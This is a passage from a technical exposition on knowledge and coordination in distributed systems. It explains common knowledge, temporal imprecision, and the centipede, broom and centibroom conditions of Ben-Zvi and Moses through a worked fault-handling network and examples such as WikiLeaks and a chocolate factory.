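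Messages also cannot cancel an action arranged in advance if the agents must never act alone. Suppose the writers are due to pause at 02:00 every night for a backup, and their programs guarantee that neither ever pauses alone. At 01:50, M finds that the backup disk is full and tells both of them not to pause. If no messages arrived, they would pause at 02:00 and have common knowledge that they were pausing. By the theorem, they have the same common knowledge at 02:00 whatever messages arrive. Since what they know must be true, both will pause even if both have received M's message. If their programs instead let them obey the message, it may reach only one of them in time, and the other will pause alone.

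If agents share a clock but there is no limit on how long a message can take to arrive, they can carry out a timetable together, but they cannot safely use messages to add actions to it or remove them.

### R2 and D2: when messages have a deadline

Halpern and Moses show that a limit on delivery times may not solve the problem. Their example has two agents, R2 and D2. Every message from R2 to D2 arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, and this is common knowledge between them. R2 sends a message m at time t_S, but m does not include the time. D2 receives it at time t_D. When do they have common knowledge that R2 sent m?

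1. D2 knows that R2 sent m as soon as it arrives, at t_D.
2. The message may have taken ε seconds, so R2 cannot be sure that D2 has it until t_S + ε.
3. D2 knows that R2 has to wait until t_S + ε. But as far as D2 can tell, m arrived immediately and t_S is the same as t_D. So D2 cannot be sure that R2's wait is over until t_D + ε.
4. As far as R2 can tell, m took ε seconds and t_D is t_S + ε. So R2 cannot be sure that D2's wait is over until t_S + 2ε.

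So at t_S + ε, R2 knows that D2 knows. At t_S + 2ε, R2 knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. In an hour they reach 3,600 levels if ε is one second, or 3.6 million if it is a millisecond. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never attain it.

We can also see this from the links between runs. Suppose R2 sends m at noon and ε is one second. R2 cannot tell whether m arrives at noon or one second later. If m arrives one second later, D2 cannot tell that run from one in which R2 sends m one second past noon and m arrives immediately. These two links move the sending time one second later. Two more links move it to two seconds past noon, and so on. Whatever the time is now, a long enough chain leads to a run in which R2 has not sent m yet.

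Halpern and Moses give two ways to fix this. One is to make the delay exact. If every message takes exactly ε seconds, and both agents have common knowledge of this, then at t_S + ε they have common knowledge that R2 sent m. The problem comes from uncertainty about the delay rather than its length, so a channel that always takes a minute is better for this purpose than one that takes either zero or one millisecond.

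The other repair, as with Alice's message to Bob, is to give them a global clock and have R2 write the sending time in the message. They then have common knowledge at t_S + ε that R2 sent it. R2 still doesn't know whether the message arrived immediately, but that no longer matters. In the network with the fault, if M always warns W1 and W2 both at once and includes the time, this repair would let them pause together at time 5, the later of the two limits on M's warnings.

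A clock that both agents can see is not enough if m does not state when it was sent. D2 then does not know when R2 sent m, and the chain above still exists, because its runs look the same to one agent or the other at the same clock reading.

R2 and D2 could also behave as if they had common knowledge, R2 from the moment it sends m and D2 from the moment it receives it. R2 would be wrong for up to ε seconds. Halpern and Moses compare this to a database with copies at several sites, where the sites record a new transaction at slightly different times. During that "window of vulnerability", the sites may hold inconsistent histories, and anything that relies on their agreement can go wrong.

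### Why any uncertainty about timing is too much

Real clocks never agree perfectly. Fagin and colleagues say that a system has *temporal imprecision* if its agents can always be slightly unsure of how their histories line up in time. More exactly, for any run r, any time m and any group of two or more agents, there are two members i and j and some other point in the system such that

- i has the same local state at that other point as at time m in r, and
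- j has the same local state at that other point as at time m + 1 in r.

Halpern and Moses proved that no group in such a system can ever gain or lose common knowledge of anything. By the definition, agent i cannot tell the other point from time m in r, so the group has common knowledge of the same facts at both. The same holds for the other point and time m + 1 in r, which agent j cannot tell apart. The group's common knowledge is therefore the same at m and m + 1, and so at every time in the run. This generalizes Chandy and Misra's result, which covers completely asynchronous systems where communication is not guaranteed.

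Small uncertainties about exactly when each agent started and exactly how long each message takes are together enough to cause temporal imprecision. Software agents on separate machines normally have both uncertainties. Their size does not matter, provided the model measures time finely enough to include them.

Exchanging more messages does not remove the uncertainty. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, consider two agents who write back and forth, where each message takes either one or two units of time. Suppose R2 and D2 do this. Here are two runs:

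| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R2 sends a message | 10 | 10 |
| D2 receives it and replies at once | 11 | 12 |
| R2 receives the reply | 13 | 13 |
| D2's clock | correct | one unit slow |

In both runs, R2 gets a reply after three units, and D2's clock reads 11 when the message arrives. Neither agent can tell the runs apart, but everything that happens to D2 happens one unit later in run 2, which is the kind of shift that temporal imprecision requires. If they keep writing with the same delays, they still can't tell the runs apart. R2 can measure the total time for a round trip, but not how much of it each direction took.

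There is one exception. If the shortest possible delay is one unit and a round trip takes two, each direction must have taken exactly one, so the delays are no longer uncertain. Gonczarowski and Moses note that new common knowledge can then arise. They prove that it cannot arise when the round trip is longer and its delays stay fixed during a run.

A system with a global clock has no temporal imprecision, because no agent can confuse time m with time m + 1. So the theorem is consistent with the repair that used a global clock and a written sending time, but it means the repair depends on the clocks agreeing exactly.

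### An apparent paradox

Taken literally, these results prove too much, because they imply that even people cannot gain common knowledge of anything new, as Halpern and Moses point out. The muddy children do not all hear and understand their father at exactly the same instant, and none of them can be certain when the others did. So his announcement never becomes common knowledge, and neither does a deal when people shake hands on it. Gonczarowski and Moses observe that, by the same reasoning, nothing new that people say in a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends, because internet delays vary.

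Yet people make agreements all the time, and engineers build systems whose parts agree and coordinate their actions, usually without considering common knowledge. Halpern and Moses ask whether this is a paradox or whether their definition of common knowledge is useless. They defend the definition and answer that only perfectly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, while most practical tasks tolerate a small difference in timing and need only some weaker state of knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses prefer to change the definition so that agents can gain common knowledge at different times.

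## Proofs for systems with delivery deadlines: when waiting replaces a confirmation

T1 must redirect no earlier than W2 pauses, but the two do not have to act at the same moment. Without delivery limits, even this is impossible in the network with the fault, because T1 would need a message chain that passes through W2, and W2 cannot send messages. With the limits in the table and a global clock, T1 can meet the requirement by waiting. In *Beyond Lamport's happened-before*, Ben-Zvi and Moses (2014) worked out how far time can replace messages when agents must act in order. They had presented a first version in 2010.

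### Waiting for W2's deadline

Suppose M's program warns W2 and T1 as soon as it detects a fault, and includes the sending time in each warning. W2 pauses the moment its warning arrives. M detects a fault at time 0, and T1's warning arrives at time 2. When can T1 redirect?

At time 2, T1 knows that M warned W2 at time 0. The limit on that channel is 5, so by time 5 W2 must have received the warning and paused. T1 can therefore redirect at time 5 without hearing from W2. If T1's own warning had taken the full 10 steps, T1 could have redirected on receipt, because the deadline for W2's warning would already have passed.

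Waiting can take longer than getting a confirmation. If W2 had a channel to T1, and W2's warning and its confirmation each took one step, T1 could redirect at time 2. Without the confirmation, T1 has to wait until time 5, no matter how early W2 pauses.

Now let W2's warning take 7 steps instead of the promised 5:

| Time W2's warning takes | W2 pauses at | T1 redirects at | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
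| 1 | 1 | 5 | correct |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | correct (a tie) |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | wrong |

In the last row, W2 keeps saving records to the faulty server for two steps after T1 has redirected the traffic. T1 cannot notice this, because its local state at time 5 is the same in all three rows. If the last row is a possible run, T1 does not know at time 5 that W2 has paused, even in the runs where W2 has.

A confirmation would have kept the order correct, because T1 would have kept waiting until after time 7. T1 could also allow a margin by waiting until time 8. This covers warnings that arrive up to three steps late, but it adds three steps to the response whenever T1's own warning arrives by time 5.

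The example also assumes that W2 pauses on receipt. If W2 may take up to 4 more steps, T1 has to wait until time 9, and if W2 may take any length of time, no wait is long enough. For a language-model agent, the limit on this delay has to cover both the software's call to the model and the model's answer. The model must also reliably choose to pause.

### The bound guarantee

Ben-Zvi and Moses state their results in terms of nodes, which are pairs (i, t) meaning agent i at time t. Let D(i, j) be the smallest total delivery limit along any route from i to j, with D(i, i) = 0. In the example network, the direct channel from M to T1 has a limit of 10, and the route through R has a total of 9 + 2 = 11, so D(M, T1) is 10. If the limit from M to R were 7, the route through R would total 9, and D(M, T1) would be 9.

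*There is a bound guarantee from (i, t) to (j, t′) exactly when t + D(i, j) ≤ t′.*

A bound guarantee from (i, t) to (j, t′) means that if i sends news at time t, and every agent on the route passes it on at once, the news reaches j by t′. For example, there is a bound guarantee from (M, 0) to (W2, 5), but not to (W2, 4).

Bound guarantees depend only on the network, so they are the same in every run, however fast the messages travel. An agent that knows the network can work them out in advance.

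### When silence carries information

A deadline also lets an agent learn from a message that does not arrive. Suppose M sends T1 an "all clear" at every time step until M detects a fault. M detects a fault at time 0, so it does not send the all-clear for that time. At time 10, T1 can conclude that M never sent it, and therefore that there is a fault.

The idea comes from Lamport's *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*. In a note on that paper, Lamport recalls being fascinated by the thought of communicating "zillions of bits of information" by not sending messages. Ben-Zvi and Moses treat an agent that sends nothing over a channel at time t as sending a null message, which "arrives" when the channel's delivery deadline passes.

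T1 needs to know both the deadline and M's program to learn anything from M's silence. Without a deadline, the missing all-clear might still be on its way. Without a fixed rule for sending all-clears, M might have skipped one for a reason other than a fault. If M never sends all-clears, it is silent whether or not there is a fault. Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, point out that silence can be informative only if the receiver would have got a message in other circumstances.

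*Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) defines precisely when silence counts as a message. An agent sends a null message "in case φ" if, provided it is working at that moment, it stays silent exactly when φ is true. The same silence can therefore have opposite meanings under different programs. If M sent a message only when it detected a fault, its silence would mean that all was well.

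Silence can produce nested knowledge. Suppose M sends all-clears to both W2 and T1. After a fault at time 0, W2 knows about it by time 5. By time 10, T1 knows about the fault and knows that W2 knows. Ben-Zvi and Moses describe a similar case in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, where agents gain nested knowledge without anyone sending a message in the meantime. However, M has to send two messages at every step when there is no fault.

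### Silence from an agent that may have crashed

Ben-Zvi and Moses assume that agents never fail. If M might crash, T1 can conclude from a missing all-clear only that M has crashed or there is a fault. Nataf and colleagues show how agents can still use silence if they know a limit on the number of crashes.

In their example, a source s holds a value that is 0 or 1, and a distant agent j needs to know whether it is 1. Three relays, p₁, p₂ and p₃, connect them. A message costs 1 from s to a relay and 1,000 from a relay to j. At most two agents can crash.

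If the value is 0, s tells all three relays and each of them tells j, at a total cost of 3,003. If the value is 1, s tells only p₂ and p₃. Relay p₁ sends j nothing if it heard nothing from s, and p₂ and p₃ send j nothing if s told them the value is 1. So when the value is 1 and nothing fails, j hears nothing from any relay.

At most two agents can have crashed, so at least one relay is silent on purpose. If p₂ or p₃ is silent on purpose, then s told that relay that the value is 1. If only p₁ is silent on purpose, then p₂ and p₃ have both crashed, so s must be working and sent p₁ nothing because the value is 1. Either way, j knows the value. The total communication cost is 2, whereas an ordinary message chain through one relay would cost 1,001.

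### News of the trigger still has to travel

Waiting removed the need for a confirmation from W2, but T1 still had to find out about the fault. Ben-Zvi and Moses describe how it can do so with a relation they call *syncausality*, which means direct information flow by messages or silence. It is Lamport's happened-before relation with null messages added. Information flows directly from (i, t) to (j, t′) in any of these cases:

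- i and j are the same agent, and t is no later than t′.
- i sends a message at t, and j receives it at t′.
- i has a channel to j but sends nothing over it at t, and t′ is t plus the channel's limit.
- Information flows directly from (i, t) to some other node, and from there to (j, t′).

A single chain can mix messages and silence. Suppose R sends T1 an all-clear at every step until M warns R. M detects a fault at time 0 and warns W2 and R. The warning reaches R at time 1, so R sends no all-clear then. T1 knows this at time 3, because the channel from R to T1 has a limit of 2. Since messages take at least one step, T1 can infer that M sent its warnings no later than time 0. T1 can therefore redirect at time 5, just as if it had received a warning itself.

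The basic theorem is:

*If agent j knows at t′ that a trigger occurred at (i, t), then information has flowed directly from (i, t) to (j, t′).*

To see why, suppose no information has flowed from (M, 0) to T1 by time t′. There is another run in which the fault does not occur, everything from which information flows to T1 by t′ stays the same, and every other message takes as long as its limit allows. M may behave differently in this run, for example by sending an all-clear instead of a warning, but a neighbour cannot notice the difference until the channel's limit runs out. By then, M's original message or silence would also have reached the neighbour. If information could still flow from the neighbour to T1 by t′, it would therefore have flowed from (M, 0) to T1 as well, contrary to the assumption. So T1 has the same local state in both runs and does not know about the fault.

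T1 therefore cannot use its clock to learn of the fault until information about it has left M, through either a message or the absence of one. If every message takes its maximum time, T1 cannot know before time 10 about a fault that occurs at time 0, whatever programs the agents run.

The theorem covers early message arrivals as well as outside triggers. Ben-Zvi and Moses count an early arrival as unpredictable because nothing guarantees it beforehand. A message that arrives exactly at its delivery deadline is predictable once it has been sent.

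### The centipede

In the first example, T1 relied on a promise that began at M, where the fault occurred. The promise can also begin further along the chain. Ben-Zvi illustrates this with a frozen bank account. Charlie must make a deposit, and Bob, a banker, must then reactivate the account before Alice may cash Charlie's cheque. If Alice tries too early, she pays a fine.

Charlie makes the deposit on day 0 and writes to Bob, Alice and Bob's supervisor, Susan. Charlie's message to Bob may take up to 10 days. Alice hears from Charlie on day 4, but with that message alone she would have to wait until day 10 to be sure that Bob knows about the deposit. Susan hears from Charlie on day 3 and immediately writes to Bob and Alice. Susan's messages to Bob take at most 4 days, so Bob must know by day 7. Alice receives Susan's message on day 8 and can cash the cheque at once.

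Susan's message gives Alice no new information about the deposit, which she already knew about. It gives her an earlier deadline for Bob.

A centipede is the general form of this pattern. For a trigger at agent i₀ at time t, and a list of agents i₁, …, iₖ, a centipede ending at time t′ is a series of nodes θ₀, θ₁, …, θₖ such that:

- θ₀ is (i₀, t), and θₖ is (iₖ, t′).
- Information flows directly from each node in the series to the next.
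- For every agent iₕ from i₁ to iₖ₋₁, there is a bound guarantee from θₕ to (iₕ, t′).

The series of nodes is the centipede's body, and the bound guarantees are its legs. In the bank example, the body runs from Charlie on day 0 to Susan on day 3, then to Alice on day 8, and its one leg runs from Susan to Bob. Neighbouring nodes in the body may coincide, as in the fault example, where θ₀ and θ₁ are both (M, 0). In that example, θ₂ is (T1, 5), and the leg runs from (M, 0) to (W2, 5).

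The knowledge gain theorem for bounded-delay systems is:

*If at time t′ iₖ knows that iₖ₋₁ knows … that i₁ knows that the trigger occurred, then there is a centipede for i₀, i₁, …, iₖ ending at t′.*

Acting in order requires this nested knowledge, so a centipede must exist whenever the last agent on the list acts. Chandy and Misra's theorem required a message chain through every agent. Here the chain can bypass any agent except the last, as long as it passes through a node from which news is sure to reach the bypassed agent in time.

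The theorem shows that T1 cannot redirect safely before time 5, whatever programs the agents run. The leg to W2 must start at M or at W2 itself, since the only channel into W2 comes from M. It can't start at W2, because no information flows from W2 to T1. So the leg starts at M, no earlier than the fault at time 0, and the limit of 5 means it cannot reach W2 before time 5.

### Why the centipede is necessary

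The proof for two responders uses a second run with slower deliveries. Suppose M detects a fault at time 0 and no centipede through W2 to T1 ends at t′. We want to show that, at t′, T1 does not know that W2 knows about the fault.

If no information has flowed from (M, 0) to T1 by t′, T1 does not know about the fault, so it cannot know that W2 does. If information has flowed, we can build a second run in which the fault still occurs and everything from which information flows to T1 by t′ stays the same, but every other message takes its maximum delivery time. T1 has the same local state at t′ in both runs.

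W2 cannot know about the fault at t′ in the second run. If it did, information would have flowed to it from (M, 0) along a chain of messages and silences. We write θ for the node that received the last message on this chain to arrive before its limit. We delayed every message that did not matter to T1, so information must also flow from θ to T1. After θ, each message or silence on the chain to W2 takes its maximum time, so there is a bound guarantee from θ to (W2, t′). These nodes would then form a centipede, which we assumed did not exist. If no message on the chain arrived early, the same argument works with (M, 0) as θ.

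So W2 does not know about the fault at t′ in the second run. T1 cannot tell the two runs apart, so in the original run it does not know that W2 knows. Ben-Zvi extends the argument to longer lists by adding one agent at a time.

The centipede's shape depends on the delivery limits. If agents have a global clock but messages may take any length of time, no bound guarantee reaches from one agent to another. The legs then have no length, and the centipede becomes an ordinary message chain through every agent on the list. If every message takes an exact, known time, information never arrives earlier than guaranteed. All the legs can then start at the trigger, so hearing from someone like Susan could not give Alice an earlier deadline.

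### What makes a centipede sufficient

A centipede may exist even when the agents lack the knowledge they need. Suppose M's message to T1 reports the fault, and the limits allow news to reach W2 by time 5, but T1 does not know whether M has also warned W2.

Ben-Zvi proves that a centipede is enough if the agents follow a "full-information protocol", in which every agent remembers its whole history and sends it to all its neighbours at every step. If each agent also acts as soon as it has the nested knowledge it needs, they act in the right order. Some protocols need more than a centipede, but no stronger pattern of communication is necessary under every protocol. Sending whole histories at every step is impractical, and in the fault example two warnings with sending times are enough.

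### When the second action must not come too late

Sometimes agents also have to limit the time between their actions. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* shows that a maximum gap can reverse which agent needs to know about the other's action. In the paper's example, a seller must deliver goods no more than 5 days after a buyer signs a contract. The seller cannot promise this, because news of the signing may take a week to arrive. But the buyer can wait to sign until it knows that the seller will have delivered by the deadline.

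Suppose that T1 must redirect no more than 4 steps after W2 pauses, so that the service is never interrupted for long. If W2 paused at time 1, T1 might miss this deadline however quickly it reacted, because its warning might not arrive until time 10. W2 therefore has to wait. It knows that T1 will have its warning by time 10, so it can pause at time 6. T1 then redirects at time 6 or when it receives its warning, whichever is later. This guarantees that T1 acts at the same time as W2 or at most 4 steps later.

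### Which results need a global clock

The centipede theorem holds with or without a global clock, as Ben-Zvi and Moses remark. Agents with a clock can always run a program that ignores it. So if agents without a clock could act in order without a centipede, agents with one could too, which the theorem rules out. The same argument applies to the other necessary condition, that news of the trigger must flow to every agent that responds.

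But the program in which T1 redirects at time 5 needs a clock that T1 and M share, because T1 has to compare the sending time in M's warning with the current time. Suppose T1 has only a stopwatch. It knows that its warning took at least one step, so W2's deadline is at most 4 steps after the warning arrives. If the warning arrives at time 2, T1 has to wait until time 6 instead of 5. If it arrives at time 10, T1 has to wait until time 14, although W2's deadline passed at time 5. *On Using Time Without Clocks via Zigzag Causality* (Dan, Manohar and Moses, 2017) shows that agents with no clocks can still coordinate using known limits on how long actions take.

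The programs that use silence also need a way to tell when a missing message was due. Lamport's method assumes reliably synchronized clocks, and in the fault example T1 has to know when it is time 10. Ben-Zvi and Moses describe a program for taking a "snapshot" of a whole system, in which every agent records its local state at the same moment. The agents choose that moment by exchanging proposed clock times, so they need a global clock.

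## Proofs about groups that act in order: when nested common knowledge is required

With a clock and delivery deadlines, T1 can safely redirect at time 5 without hearing from the writers. But T2 has to redirect at the same moment. Suppose M's warnings reach both switchers at time 2, and R plays no part. By time 5, each switcher knows that the writers have paused. But T1 does not know whether T2 has received its warning, which may take up to 10 steps to arrive. If T1 redirected at time 5, it would also do so in a run where T2 had heard nothing.

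*The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks*, by Ben-Zvi and Moses, shows that when two groups act in order, the members of the second must have common knowledge that the first group has common knowledge of the trigger. The switchers lack this knowledge, which in their case is C_T C_W(fault). Each further group adds another layer of common knowledge.

### The broom

The writers' task involves only one group. To pause together, they need common knowledge of the fault, and for this the network must contain a pattern called a broom. For a trigger at agent i₀ at time t, and a group G that acts at time t′, a broom is a node θ (an agent at a particular time) such that:

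- Information flows directly from (i₀, t) to θ, through messages or silence.
- For every agent i in G, there is a bound guarantee from θ to (i, t′), so news that leaves θ is sure to reach i by t′.

M is the only agent that can reach both writers, so θ must be at M, at time 0 or later. News from M may take 5 steps to reach W2. The writers therefore cannot pause together before time 5, even if both warnings arrive at time 1.

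Ben-Zvi gives an example in which a relay shortens the wait. WikiLeaks passes a secret to *El País* and *The New York Times*, which must publish it at the same moment. If WikiLeaks sends both papers time-stamped messages at time t, they must wait until t + 10. In another run, WikiLeaks also tells a middleman, who passes it on to both papers. By t + 7, each paper knows that the other knows the secret, and by t + 8 every message has arrived. But the papers must still wait until t + 9, because the middleman's messages were not guaranteed to arrive before then.

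Common knowledge requires only one broom, even though it involves infinitely many levels of nested knowledge and each level requires a centipede, the pattern for single agents acting in order. Ben-Zvi shows that the broom's node can serve as every intermediate part of all these centipedes, however long they are.

A broom also does not require a broadcast. In a framework that Apt, Witzel and Zvesper studied, a group can gain common knowledge only if someone sends a message to the whole group at once. *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, by Ben-Zvi and Moses, explains that separate messages can be enough in their model because that model takes the agents' program into account. W1 can count on W2 getting a warning because M's program always warns both.

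### What each group must know

Let I₁, …, Iₖ be groups that respond to a trigger in that order. A program achieves an *ordered joint response* if, whenever a member of some group Iₕ acts, the following conditions hold:

- The trigger occurs, and every member of I₁, …, Iₕ acts.
- The members of each of these groups act at the same time.
- I₁ acts no earlier than the trigger, and each later group acts no earlier than the group before it.

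The same agent may belong to more than one group. Ben-Zvi and Moses proved that when group Iₕ acts, this formula holds:

*C_Iₕ C_Iₕ₋₁ … C_I₁ (the trigger has occurred).*

The proof uses the induction rule: if φ always implies that everyone in a group knows φ and χ, then φ always implies that the group has common knowledge of χ.

We already know that the writers have common knowledge of the fault, C_W(fault), when they pause. If they remember pausing, they keep it, because the same proof works with "both writers have paused" in place of "both writers are pausing".

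Now let φ be "the switchers are redirecting" and χ be C_W(fault). T1's local state determines whether it redirects. If T1 is redirecting, then both T1 and T2 are redirecting at every point T1 cannot rule out. At each of those points, the writers must already have paused or be pausing, so χ holds there. The same is true for T2. By the rule, the switchers have common knowledge of χ, which is written C_T C_W(fault). For a third group, we would repeat the step with this formula as χ.

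The writers have to remember that they paused, because the switchers may act later. If W1 is a language-model agent and its record of the pause drops out of its context, the writers may no longer have common knowledge of the fault when the switchers redirect.

Agents that forget their actions need the same pattern of communication as agents that remember them. We could give every agent a log of its own actions that it never consults. The log would not change what the agents do or which messages they send, but the proof would then apply to them.

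### The centibroom

The pattern for several groups is a centibroom, which is a centipede with a broom in place of each leg. For a trigger at (i₀, t) and groups I₁, …, Iₖ, a centibroom ending at time t′ is a series of nodes θ₀, θ₁, …, θₖ such that:

- θ₀ is (i₀, t).
- Information flows directly from each node in the series to the next.
- For each h from 1 to k, there is a bound guarantee from θₕ to (i, t′) for every agent i in Iₕ.

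Neighbouring nodes may coincide. (The names have changed over time. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* notes that "centibroom" originally meant what is now called a broom, and Ben-Zvi calls today's centibroom a "generalized centipede".)

The nested common knowledge gain theorem is:

*If C_Iₖ … C_I₁ (the trigger has occurred) holds at time t′, then there is a centibroom for i₀, I₁, …, Iₖ ending at t′.*

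Since an ordered joint response requires this knowledge, a centibroom must exist whenever the last group acts.

### From a long centipede to one node

Ben-Zvi and Moses prove the theorem by choosing a nested formula so long that its centipede has to use the same node for a whole group.

Suppose that M detects a fault at time 0 and the writers have common knowledge of it at time 4. Then every nested formula about them holds, including one with ten operators:

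*K_W1 K_W2 K_W1 K_W2 … K_W1 K_W2 (fault).*

This formula requires a centipede whose body has ten positions after the trigger. The positions are assigned alternately to W2 and W1, and each holds a node from which news is sure to reach the assigned writer by time 4.

Whenever the body moves to a different node, it also moves to a later time. There are only five times, from 0 to 4, so the ten positions hold at most five different nodes, and some node fills at least two positions. These positions are next to each other, because the body never goes back in time. One of them serves W1 and the other serves W2. News from this node is therefore sure to reach both writers by time 4, which makes the node a broom. The example network has no such node, so the writers cannot have common knowledge of the fault at time 4.

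The same counting works for a group of any size. Let g be the number of agents in the group and d = t′ − t + 1 the number of available times. We list the whole group d times, which gives g × d positions and at most d different nodes. Some node must fill at least g neighbouring positions, and these include every member of the group.

For the writers and switchers together, we use the formula

*(K_T1 K_T2)ᵈ (K_W1 K_W2)ᵈ (fault),*

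where the power d means that the bracket appears d times in a row. C_T C_W(fault) implies this formula, which requires a single centipede. Its body serves the writers first and then the switchers. By the counting argument, the first stretch contains a node that serves both writers, and the second contains a node that serves both switchers. Information flows from the first of these nodes to the second because both lie on the same body. Together with the trigger, they form a centibroom. (The published proof displays the groups in reverse order at one step, but its argument relies on the order given here.)

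Ben-Zvi gives a second proof, based on the result that a group's common knowledge depends only on the unpredictable events from which a broom reaches the whole group. Unpredictable events include early message arrivals as well as outside triggers, and Ben-Zvi treats the agents' starting conditions in the same way. When M's warning reaches T1 at time 2, T1 learns about the fault. But the early arrival adds nothing to the switchers' common knowledge, because T1 cannot pass the news on to T2.

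### When the writers and switchers can act

Suppose M detects a fault at time 0 and immediately warns both writers and both switchers in messages that include the sending time. The writers use the broom at (M, 0) to pause at time 5.

If M does not alert R, the switchers have to rely on M as well. All three nodes of their centibroom, θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂, are then (M, 0). News from M is sure to reach both writers by time 5 and both switchers by time 10, so the switchers can redirect at time 10.

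Now suppose that M also alerts R, and the alert arrives at time 1. R immediately forwards it to both switchers and adds the time of receipt. The centibroom now has these nodes:

- θ₀ and θ₁ are both (M, 0), from which news is sure to reach the writers by time 5.
- θ₂ is (R, 1), from which news is sure to reach the switchers by time 3.

The switchers have common knowledge of the fault at time 3, but they have to wait for the writers. They can redirect at time 5, the same step at which the writers pause. The alert to R saves them five steps.

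How much time R saves depends on when its alert arrives:

| R receives the alert at | R's messages are sure to arrive by | The switchers redirect at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 11 | 10 |

In the last row, the switchers use M's own warnings, which are sure to have reached both of them by time 10.

In general, if R receives the alert at time s, the switchers redirect at s + 2, but never before time 5 or after time 10. Both switchers can work out the same redirect time early enough to act on it. No program can do better with these deliveries, because only M and R can reach both switchers, and only M can reach both writers.

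R's message should include both the time M sent the alert and the time R received it. The switchers need the first to work out when the writers will pause, and the second to work out when the other switcher is sure to have R's message. If R left out M's sending time, the switchers would know only that M sent the alert at least one step before R received it. For an alert that reached R at time 3, they would have to wait until time 7 instead of time 5.

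### Why a broom for each group is not enough

An ordered joint response requires a broom for each group and a centipede for every pair of agents from successive groups. Ben-Zvi and Moses conclude that these patterns are not enough.

We can see why by adding a second relay, Q, to the network. M can reach Q within 9 steps. Q can reach each writer within 1 step and each switcher within 10, but it has no channel to R. M's alerts reach both relays at time 1, and both relays forward them immediately. Q's messages to the switchers happen to arrive at time 2.

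At time 3, the agents know a great deal:

- The writers have common knowledge of the fault, through a broom at (Q, 1).
- The switchers have common knowledge of the fault, through a broom at (R, 1).
- Each switcher knows, from Q's message, that the writers have common knowledge of the fault.

The switchers still can't redirect. Q's message to T2 could have taken until time 11, so T1 does not know that T2 has it. T1 knows that T2 has R's message, but that message contains no information about whether Q received its alert. No information flows from (Q, 1) to (R, 1), so these nodes do not form a centibroom. The switchers have to wait until time 5, when they can rely on M's direct warnings to the writers.

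If there were a channel from Q to R and Q's message reached R at time 2, R could forward it to both switchers by time 4. The nodes (M, 0), (Q, 1) and (R, 2) would then form a centibroom, and the switchers could redirect at time 4.

### When the patterns are enough

A broom or centibroom helps only if the agents send useful information along it. Ben-Zvi proves that a broom is enough for common knowledge if the agents follow a full-information protocol, in which they send their whole histories to all their neighbours at every step.

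Suppose there is a broom at θ for a group that is to act at time t′. Let φ be the fact that the time is t′ and the agent at θ knew about the trigger. By t′, every member of the group has received that agent's history and can read the clock, so everyone knows φ. This holds in every run where φ is true, because the delivery deadlines are the same in every run. By the induction rule, the group has common knowledge of the trigger.

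As with R2 and D2, the members need a shared clock, here to recognize that t′ has come.

The argument extends to a centibroom with two groups. Let φ now be the fact that the time is t′ and the agent at θ₂ knew that the agent at θ₁ had known about the trigger. Whenever φ holds, every member of the second group knows φ, for the same reason as before. The argument for one group shows that the first group has common knowledge of the trigger. So the second group has common knowledge that the first group has common knowledge of the trigger.

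If every group acts as soon as it has the knowledge it needs, the agents achieve an ordered joint response, and no other program is faster under the same delivery times. In practice, they may need far fewer messages. In the original network, M sends five messages and R sends two.

### Orders that branch

Some tasks have several triggers, or groups that don't need to wait for each other. Ben-Zvi and Moses call such a task a *general ordered response* and describe it with a graph, in which an arrow from one action to another means that the first happens no later than the second. Actions in a loop must all happen at the same moment, so we can merge them into one group. Merging every loop leaves a graph with no loops, whose arrows show the order of the groups.

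A group acts if and only if all the triggers that lead to it have occurred. Each path from a trigger to a group is itself an ordered joint response, so when a group acts, there must be a centibroom for every path that leads to it.

Ben-Zvi illustrates this with a factory that makes chocolate bars. Human operators start the flow of chocolate and the flow of crunchy pieces, and these are the two triggers. Three groups of machines respond:

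- The valves of the first mixing bowl open together once both ingredients are flowing.
- The valves of the second bowl, which prepares the coating, open together once the chocolate is flowing.
- The coating, tempering and wrapping machines start together once both bowls are working.

Three paths lead to the last group: from the chocolate through the first bowl, from the crunchy pieces through the first bowl, and from the chocolate through the second bowl. The factory therefore needs three centibrooms before the last machines can start. The two bowls don't need to open at the same time.

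The switchers' task becomes a branching one if they must also wait until the spare server is ready. They then need a broom from the agent that reports this, B, as well as their centibroom from M. In this example, B learns at time 3 that the server is ready and immediately tells both switchers, with a delivery limit of 4, so the news is sure to reach them by time 7. If R receives its alert at time 1, the centibroom from M exists from time 5, so the switchers can redirect at time 7. The writers still pause at time 5.

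### Designing a snapshot program

Brooms can also guide program design. For example, a snapshot program records every agent's local state and the messages in transit, so that the system can return to that point after a failure. Agents may need a snapshot after an unpredictable event, such as a storm warning. Recording is then a simultaneous response by all the agents, so it has to wait for a broom that reaches everyone.

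Ben-Zvi and Moses used this condition to design a program that always records at the earliest possible time. They define the radius of agent j, Rad(j), as the largest value of D(j, h) for any agent h. News from j is sure to reach everyone within Rad(j) steps. If j knows about the request at time t, then (j, t) is a broom for the whole system at time t + Rad(j). The program works as follows:

1. The agent that receives the request at time t proposes to record at t plus its own radius. It sends this proposal to its neighbours.
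2. An agent that receives a proposal at time t works out t plus its own radius, and takes the earlier of this time and the proposed one. If the result is earlier than its current plan, it adopts the new time and sends it to its neighbours.
3. Each agent records its local state when the clock reaches its planned time.

For example, suppose agent A is at the edge of a network and has a radius of 13. It can reach a central agent, H, within 10 steps, and H has a radius of 3. A receives a request at time 0 and proposes time 13. A's message reaches H at time 1, so H proposes time 4. If no other agent can propose an earlier time, everyone records at time 4. If A's message had taken 10 steps, H could not have proposed a time earlier than 13.

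The earliest proposal is guaranteed to reach every agent by its proposed time, so they all record together. No program can make them record sooner under the same delivery times, because every broom for the whole system starts at an agent that knows about the request, and that agent would have proposed the earlier time.

Each agent keeps recording incoming messages until the channels' delivery limits have passed, to capture those that were in transit. Ben-Zvi adds a mark to any message sent after the snapshot so that the receiver leaves it out of the recording.

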